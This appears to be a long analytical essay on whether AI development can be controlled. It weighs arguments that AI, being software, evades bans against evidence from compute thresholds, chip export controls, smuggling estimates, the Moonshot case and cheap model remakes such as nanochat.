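# Can AI Development Be Controlled If It Is Software That Small Teams Can Write?

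## The argument that AI, as software, escapes control

Governments have sought some control over AI development for reasons including fear of misuse, military rivalry and concern that very capable systems could escape human direction. Critics have long replied that AI is software, which a few people with ordinary computers can write without anybody noticing, so a law against it would mainly determine who builds it first. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quotes an early version of this argument by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the early 1990s that passing laws against human-level AI "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

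Whether the answer is good depends on facts about equipment, skill and copying, and on what a government wants to achieve.

### Training, weights and compute

Most current AI systems are built on a model, which consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run the program on data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then store the weights in files. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, while producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

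Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a measure of speed in operations per second. The total FLOP needed for a given ability falls over time as researchers find better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

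Control over a model depends heavily on what the developer does with the weights after training. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the files on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can refuse a customer or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the files online for anyone to download. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People often call such models "open-source", though strictly that term also implies published code and, in some uses, published data.

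### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Software development leaves little physical trace that an outsider could detect (the trace premise).
2. A few skilled people suffice to do it (the people premise).
3. Ordinary equipment suffices (the equipment premise).
4. Anyone who holds code or weights can copy them without limit and send them anywhere (the copying premise).

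The conclusion is that a state cannot enforce a ban on AI development, and that attempting one will drive the work into secrecy or to less careful states.

"Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage", McGinnis (2010) wrote in *Accelerating AI*, whereas a nuclear bomb needs infrastructure and money that most groups other than states lack. A treaty on AI would also be far harder to verify, he argued, because a bomb depends on few technologies, while many routes may lead to human-level AI and researchers will probably find more. He doubted that a state could enforce a prohibition even on its own residents. McGinnis was responding to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that lead to such AI and suggested that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath. McGinnis replied that many scientists would refuse the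 oath, many governments would not let their scientists keep it, and even a willing scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI. He wanted the United States to fund research into safe AI instead.

If all four premises are true, a determined developer could evade a ban, but the premises do not show that anyone would want to. The argument also needs a motive, and McGinnis gives the usual one, which is that AI brings wealth and military strength, so a state that holds back leaves both to its rivals. This motive does not depend on AI being software, since it would apply equally to a technology that nobody could hide. Evidence on the four premises can therefore settle whether a state could enforce a ban, but not whether states would agree to one.

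### Bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) makes the argument at greater length. Goertzel and Pitt were developers of OpenCog, an open-source AI project that a ban would have stopped. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's. They consider the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is a real prospect in the short or medium term. The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

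They argued that after such a moment some nations might ban the technology, but others would pursue it eagerly for its benefits. States find it hard to reach and enforce agreements even against threats as plain as nuclear weapons and pollution, and a technology in the middle of a breakthrough would advance faster than they could negotiate. Governments might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons if severe technical bottlenecks still lay between the Sputnik moment and full AGI. Even then, a nation that ignored an AGI ban would be much harder to catch than one that broke a nuclear treaty, because nuclear development and testing tend to have large physical effects that foreign nations can observe from a distance. They wrote that monitoring would be "next to impossible".

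They also thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. If countries systematically violated it, the work would move from cooperating developed countries to "rogue nations". That would slow AGI down somewhat, but make it less likely that its first builders would care about ethics.

A ban before the Sputnik moment would face a different problem. Early AI already makes money and improves quality of life, so if one nation slowed down, others would speed up to gain the benefits it gave up. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the AltaVista of 1997 because newer ones contain a step towards AGI. They also could not see how a ban on AI-based trading would work in practice, because it was unclear who would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved linear regression with stronger machine-learning code. The example illustrates why AI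 software is hard to control, since one person could make the change on an office computer without any outsider seeing it.

A critic could reply that the law need only forbid general AI and leave useful narrow AI alone. Goertzel and Pitt answered that nobody knows where to draw the line between them. They believed in the distinction but could not turn it into a rigorous test, and a workshop of about a dozen AGI specialists had tried to devise such tests without reaching a definite conclusion. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. This is a real difficulty, but it lies in drafting the law rather than in detecting violations, and lawyers meet it in other fields. Scherer thinks any legal definition of AI will cover too much or too little, and that legal systems have plenty of practice with both faults. A law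 can also avoid the word "general" by using a measured quantity instead, as compute thresholds do.

Goertzel and Pitt looked for historical cases of an advanced economy slowing down a technology of this kind and found only nuclear power research. They thought it a poor parallel because, unlike AI, its perceived economic benefit was modest, it stayed within one sector, everyone knew what the restrictions covered, and the risks were immediate.

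Part of Goertzel and Pitt's argument has not held up. In 2012 they called the idea that a modern government would try to hold back existing narrow AI "remote and absurd". In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and some 370 AI-related measures that members of US state legislatures introduced in 2026 alone. But the laws he describes govern how firms use AI, or what developers must test and disclose, and are much less restrictive than the ban Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI explicitly, and that people who expect it should ask how to manage and guide it, which is a narrower claim than that AI cannot be controlled.

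Another passage of their paper fits poorly with the people premise. They observed that the many existing terrorist groups make little use of public knowledge about dangerous technologies. They thought this was because people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into a working system, though they admitted that nobody can say how far this protection extends. If they were right, skill can stay scarce even when information and equipment are not, and "a few people" has to mean a few people with that skill.

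### Replies in favour of regulation

Three years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, collected the proposals for regulation and the objections to them. One proposal would give AGI research its own review boards, modelled on those for medical and social research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. Another was a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern"; if it did, member states would have to regulate or temporarily halt it. A third, from the researcher Carl Shulman, would use AI for enforcement. Narrow AI could search surveillance data for forbidden projects. Machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's laboratories but be able to report only treaty violations, which would protect state secrets.

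The objections in their survey are mostly about incentives. One nation outside the agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and restraint by some could encourage others to hurry. Developers who see the rules as a nuisance may follow the letter of them but not the intent. Mass surveillance is ethically troubling and politically unpopular. The economist James Miller went furthest, arguing that a secret programme would be so easy to run that most nations might break a treaty against it, and that a state that believed it was losing the race might think a nuclear first strike worthwhile.

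Sotala and Yampolskiy repeated the claim that a developer could hide AGI far more easily than nuclear weapons, but added that advanced research tends to need "major investments which might plausibly be detected", even without elaborate surveillance. They were "generally supportive of regulation", arguing that states have brought many technologies under international rules and that an AGI arms race would be among the worst outcomes. They did not claim to know which kind of regulation would work best.

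Sotala and Yampolskiy took the claim about secrecy from McGinnis and Miller, and Scherer took the claim that AI research is cheap from McGinnis. None of these works measures how much equipment, money or staff a significant advance requires. Through the 2010s, the premises about traces, people and equipment were plausible assertions that authors repeated from one another.

Scherer, a practising lawyer, gave the most careful account of why AI research is hard to regulate, naming four features. The research is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because people working on a single component can be far apart. It is discrete, because different people can design the parts of a system at different times and places without conscious coordination. And it is opaque, because the makers can keep the inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer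 them. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nine users made nineteen changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.

Regulators of older hazards, such as nuclear plants and chemical works, knew who was responsible and where to find them. These plants cost so much that only governments and large companies could build them, and the staff had to be on site. The participants in an AI project, however, may live in several countries and have no contract with one another. Scherer also thought that many firms would move their AI work offshore if rules at home became too intrusive.

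His four features only partly match the four premises. Discreetness covers the premises about trace and equipment. Diffuseness differs from the premise about people, since a project can have hundreds of contributors and still have no single location. Opacity matters only once a regulator has found the system and wants to know what is inside it.

Scherer argued that regulation was possible despite these difficulties. Courts have long divided liability among the makers of a car's components, and they could do the same for software. Legislators could reduce opacity by requiring firms to publish the code of systems they sell. He also saw AI development moving away from small, scattered developers and toward large companies. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought within two years. Other large technology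 companies also had major AI projects. He conceded that one person with a personal computer can do AI work, but large organisations have more money, staff and machines. If computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

Figures from his footnotes show how much that "if" matters. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second, and a typical laptop of 2012 about 5 × 10^10. At full speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take the supercomputer a little under a year and the laptop more than 600,000 years. Both kinds of computer have become much faster since, but the comparison explains why someone could realistically write a program in a garage but not train a large model there. The equipment premise then depends on how many FLOP a dangerous ability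 requires, how quickly algorithmic progress lowers that number, and whether people without a supercomputer can rent or pool enough machines.

Scherer proposed a certification scheme. Makers of certified AI systems would have limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would face strict liability, meaning they would pay even if they had not been careless. Such a scheme works on anyone who sells a product and has assets to lose, but it would do little about a hidden project with nothing for sale.

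### The argument in 2026

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, has restated the argument as it applies to current models. He ranks dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because satellites can see enrichment plants and seismometers can register tests. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and large trials or a sudden vaccination campaign would attract notice. He ranks AI as the hardest. Weight files can be sent across the world in seconds, the main methods are published, and training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. For a determined developer, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". A laboratory that disliked supervision could move abroad, spread its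 work over several places or publish its models.

His example of a rented cluster is weaker evidence than he suggests. The cluster belongs to a cloud company, which knows who pays for it and how many chips the customer uses, so a workload that no satellite could identify may still appear in the company's records. An amount that someone could charge to a credit card is also unlikely to pay for training a frontier model.

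Koonin thinks a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, and that such regulation is already under way. He also wants frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. But he rejects the idea that any such rule can restrain AI development worldwide. By contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper that Koonin mentions, wants a US-China détente built on AI arms control.

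### Five objects and four aims

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "control" in different senses. A state can try to control at least five things, and the premises apply more to some of them than to others.

| Object of control | What a state would act on | Premises that bear most on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The manufacture, sale and location of advanced processors | Equipment |
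| Training runs | The large computations that produce a model | Trace, equipment |
| Ideas and code | Papers, methods and programs | People, copying |
| Weights | The files of a finished model | Copying |
| People | Where researchers work, and what they may publish or teach | People |

A state may want to know who is developing what, to slow the work down, to exclude some actors such as a rival army or a criminal group, or to forbid the work to everyone. Some of these aims can tolerate more evasion than others. A reporting rule that covers the ten largest developers and misses a thousand small ones still gives a government most of the information it wants about the frontier. A worldwide prohibition that misses one capable developer may have failed completely, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about a single uncooperative nation. The old argument is against prohibition, but people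 often use it as though it also ruled out the other three aims.

Recent proposals for controlling AI have different aims. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow, or "pace", automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank in Washington, discusses their letter in a 2026 report and recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would monitor AI development rather than slow it. The choice of what to control matters just as much in law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the licensing of models and the classification of AI research, which would make ideas official secrets, as two separate proposals under the US Constitution.

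The argument can fail for one object and aim but hold for another. Suppose a large company trains a frontier model in its own data centre and then publishes the weights. Its government wants to see the training run. It knows the company and the building, and it can order the company to report what it is doing or be fined. The model being software doesn't prevent this. A month later, the same government wants to keep the weights from a foreign army. Here the argument holds, because the army may have downloaded them on the first day, and if it did not, thousands of other people can send it a copy. Had the company kept the model hosted, the government could have told it to refuse foreign customers, and the army would have had to steal the files.

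### Where the evidence lies

Compute thresholds and export controls on chips test the equipment premise, because they can work only if frontier training needs hardware that a state can count or withhold. Cheap remakes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek test whether models can be built with little hardware. They also show how few people such work requires. Research on a handful of chips raises the equipment question for new methods instead of finished models.

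Training over the internet matters to the trace premise because developers might no longer need the single large building that an inspector would look for. Past weapons programmes show how long states have kept large projects hidden, and a proposed AI treaty shows what inspectors would need to find such a project.

The oldest evidence on the copying premise comes from the United States' attempt to stop the export of encryption software, which also tests the prediction that restriction sends the work abroad. Secrecy law raises the same problem for ideas that researchers carry in their heads, and bears on the related claim that governments will turn AI into a military secret. The US export order of June 2026 covered two hosted Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose files were still held by their developer, Anthropic, whereas anyone could download the files for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight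 model.

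## Why hardware is easier to regulate: chip controls and compute thresholds

A program can be copied and given away without its owner losing it, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, has to be bought from someone, and draws electricity whenever it runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, bases its case for regulating AI through hardware on this difference. It compares the things a developer needs to make a model and concludes that compute is the easiest for a government to control.

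### Four properties of compute

The paper gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning a seller or a state can deny it to a particular user. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and each type has a known speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a rule that binds a handful of companies covers nearly all the world's advanced chips. The paper also rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on these four properties.

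| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Talent scores low on quantifiability because nobody has a good way to compare researchers. The authors add that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do to people. Trained models score high on concentration because few organisations can produce frontier models, but low on detectability because a copy can run on a few machines.

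Because compute can be measured, a regulator can convert a legal compute threshold into a number of chips. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s working for ninety days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s over the same period, or a single H100 almost 800 years.

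Each H100 can draw about 700 watts, so the chips for the larger run would use about 22 megawatts, before cooling and networking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and describes the signs of such a site. Data centres already meter their electricity, an inspector can convert the power figure into a rough number of FLOP, and infrared imaging can pick up the heat of an undeclared site. These signs are much fainter for small runs. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is roughly what a large supermarket might draw.

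Power use shows how big a computer is but not whether it is training a model or, as in Koonin's example, forecasting the weather. Cloud companies have more detailed data, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. The classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

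The supply chain begins with a designer, usually Nvidia. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Other firms build the chips into servers for data centres, many of which belong to a few large cloud companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. In 2020 TSMC did about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing of chips with the smallest features, and Samsung did the rest. A new competitor can't appear quickly, because the ultraviolet machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

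This concentration could weaken. Sastry and colleagues mention that a manufacturer might make high-end chips without ASML's machines, though much less efficiently, and Ansari thinks the period in which hardware controls are practical is already getting shorter. Stronger controls are not ready yet. One proposal is to put a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip to count its operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough machines.

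The four properties also apply to large quantities of compute. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They accept that a specialised model trained with little compute could still be dangerous, for example in military use, and other kinds of rules would have to address that risk.

### Laws that count compute

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers a law covers. Three rules show how.

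| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
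| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

None of these rules forbids a training run of any size. Unlike the others, the American order covered hardware as well as models. Owners had to report any cluster that had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Ansari thinks this short-lived order at least showed that a government can administer compute reporting, although nobody learned how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to lie.

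All three deliberately exclude small developers. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs around $21 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. A well-funded start-up could therefore reach the European threshold, but a lone hobbyist could not. California's revenue test also exempts start-ups from the heavier duties. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it finds the model as capable as those above the threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

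Laws of this kind don't require a state to find every hobbyist, unless hobbyists can build something as dangerous as the models the laws cover. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so the threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Algorithmic progress creates the opposite problem, because a model below the threshold can come to match an earlier one above it.

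Regulators also depend on figures that developers supply. Ansari found no independent technical method in the European or American rules for checking that a company had reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its runs. This gap would be a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals. It matters less for a company that does business in Europe, because the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a cloud provider's bills would show how many chip-hours the company bought.

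### Export controls and smuggling

Reporting rules apply to companies that mostly want to obey the law, but export controls have to work against buyers who are trying to evade them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Policy has moved back and forth since then. In April 2025 the department began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that by 2026 exporters could seek permission to sell China the H20 and the more powerful H200. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

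The most detailed public estimate of how many chips got through is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch used two methods. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers in restricted chips by the amount each one sells. The export method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer method about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

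The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling stays hidden. Earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security for 2024 and by the newsletter ChinaTalk for both years, were lower but overlapped with Epoch AI's. A later estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis appears to be higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. SemiAnalysis gave no chip count, but that would be about 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s, a common Blackwell model.

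Nvidia disputes that chip smuggling is significant. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson who put diversion in recent court cases at under half of one per cent and called it "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic compute. But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, or roughly a third of China's.

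In the largest known chip-smuggling case, US prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, of selling about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the labels on real servers, then stuck them on dummies to deceive inspectors. The prosecutors have not yet proved these charges.

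US officials say the physical evidence should have exposed the scheme. OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to house what it had bought, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared".

People can detect diverted hardware by comparing records, but often only after it has gone, and only if someone has the duty and the staff to do so. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a comparison of customs records in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

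How much smuggling damages the controls depends on their aim. If they were meant to keep advanced chips out of China entirely, they have failed, because an army that wants a few thousand can probably get them. But they may still have slowed large-scale development. Epoch AI's figures imply that China, even counting smuggled chips, had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have spent so heavily on data centres. But smuggled chips also cost more, and Epoch AI estimates that they resell for one and a half to two times the original price.

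### Moonshot and rented chips

In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of getting around the controls. Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He made the claim while accusing Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model into Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model.

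Moonshot did not immediately respond, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. The claim about Thailand did not by itself establish a violation, because a Chinese company could at the time legally rent restricted chips in many foreign data centres. Such renting was legal, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate.

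Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, supports part of the accusation. A person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing said the company got access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but Bloomberg could not tell whether it rented them lawfully or bought them. Moonshot declined to comment. Moonshot's main supply seems to have been a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips belonging to its investor Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources said these were H200s, which Alibaba denied. If the sources were right, the cluster could complete a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, again assuming it ran at 40 per cent of full speed.

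In November Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell type, under contracts signed in August. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* values each server at 13.5 million yuan, about 350 per cent above the American price. The documents placed the servers in China, but Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US licence for them. This time Moonshot responded. It disputed the documents and said that it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had neither joined nor authorised the financing, according to HK01's *黃仁勳出軌丨諜影重重下 月之暗面被指內地租用Nvidia頂級AI晶片*. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Even if the documents were accurate, these servers could not have trained Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced the model in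 July, before the contracts were signed.

The accusation is evidence that chips are getting past the controls, but it does little to support the equipment premise. Moonshot appears to have needed thousands of chips, whether or not it got them lawfully, and every supplier in these accounts dealt in Nvidia hardware.

BIS began restricting foreign rental of computing power in November 2026. It had previously told companies that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. An operator whose chips are already installed may also need permission if it starts serving such customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS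 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, so a Chinese customer within the limit could barely reach it.

A customer might try to get around the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together linked data centres that share workloads. Someone would still have to discover the link, however. Suppliers must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests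 that it doubted whether existing law was enough.

The same rule extended U.S. control over chips and formally withdrew a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. One provision of that regulation placed a general licensing control on exports of advanced model weights, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this control is gone.

### Abilities gained outside the training count

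Even a perfect count of training compute would not fully measure a model's capability. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes how the link between the two has weakened. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers now add reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems step by step and improves its ability much more per FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and its reasoning model o1, at a high setting, scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent additional training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed either point. Part of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer before it answered.

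Most laws count reasoning training toward the total but give each FLOP the same weight, so a developer could stay under a threshold and still produce a model more capable than lawmakers expected. This gap may narrow as reasoning training grows. Epoch AI found that the compute used for it had been rising about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than for pre-training, and a developer that uses that much will eventually exceed the threshold anyway.

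Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", because the usual rules count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones. The EU counts the compute used to generate this data, but the American order did not. Both methods require a strong model to exist first, so a threshold can cover the company that first reaches a new level of ability but miss those that copy it a few months later.

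*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines "non-model gains", which are improvements made after training that leave the underlying model unchanged. One source is inference, since a model often does better with more compute for each question. With a technique that combines many attempts, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

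Another source is the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. A third is access to information the developer never had, such as classified data or secret knowledge of weapons. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

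These gains weaken training thresholds more than they weaken chip controls. Heavy inference uses the same kinds of chip as training, so a country short of hardware will also struggle to run many copies of a model or use much computing power on each answer. Better surrounding software is a problem for both kinds of rule, because it costs little and anyone can copy it. Specialised data can be just as cheap to use, but only a few governments and laboratories hold the most sensitive kinds. Goemans and colleagues want governments to add rules for cloud companies, AI systems and the organisations that provide those systems. They would keep the rules on models, which they accept will remain important in the coming years.

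Critics have also attacked thresholds as a measure of risk. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, replying to this kind of criticism in a paper the same year, agreed that compute is a crude proxy but proposed using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then base a developer's obligations on tests of the model itself. Epoch AI similarly defends thresholds, arguing that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, that an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most.

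Hooker's criticism is strong against a law that treats 10^26 FLOP as the point where danger begins. It is weaker against a reporting requirement, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to file some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, but lawmakers can predict some of these cases. A model trained only on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen even if its training used far less compute than a chatbot's, so the American order set the threshold for such models a thousand times lower. Lawmakers can't make such an exception for a danger that a small developer discovers first.

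## What small teams can build: GPT-2 remakes, DeepSeek and low-cost reasoning models

Laws that exempt small developers are based on the assumption that nobody can build much with little compute. Several widely reported projects seem to contradict this, but they differ in how much of the model the developers built themselves. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a weak model from scratch for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two. DeepSeek trained a strong one from scratch, using thousands of chips. The s1 and TinyZero teams spent a few dollars improving models that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

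### GPT-2 for under $50

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and wrote fluent paragraphs, but its longer texts lost coherence. OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Karpathy's nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines, trains a small chatbot from raw text, and he has used it to find out how cheaply one can now match GPT-2. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he compares GPT-2 with his January 2026 run. The notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* describe a faster run six weeks later.

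| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, 29 January 2026 | nanochat, 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 Google TPU v3 processors | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Cost | About $43,000 | $73 | About $43, at the same rent |
| CORE score | 0.2565 | 0.2585 | 0.2690 (average of five runs) |

CORE combines the results of 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The measure is noisy. When Karpathy repeated one record-setting run seven times with the same settings, the results ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's score.

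Other sources give slightly different figures for the latest version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text for a university course, puts the cost at $48 for about two hours. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the project, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March that was still the record in June. At $24 an hour for the eight chips, that run would cost about $40.

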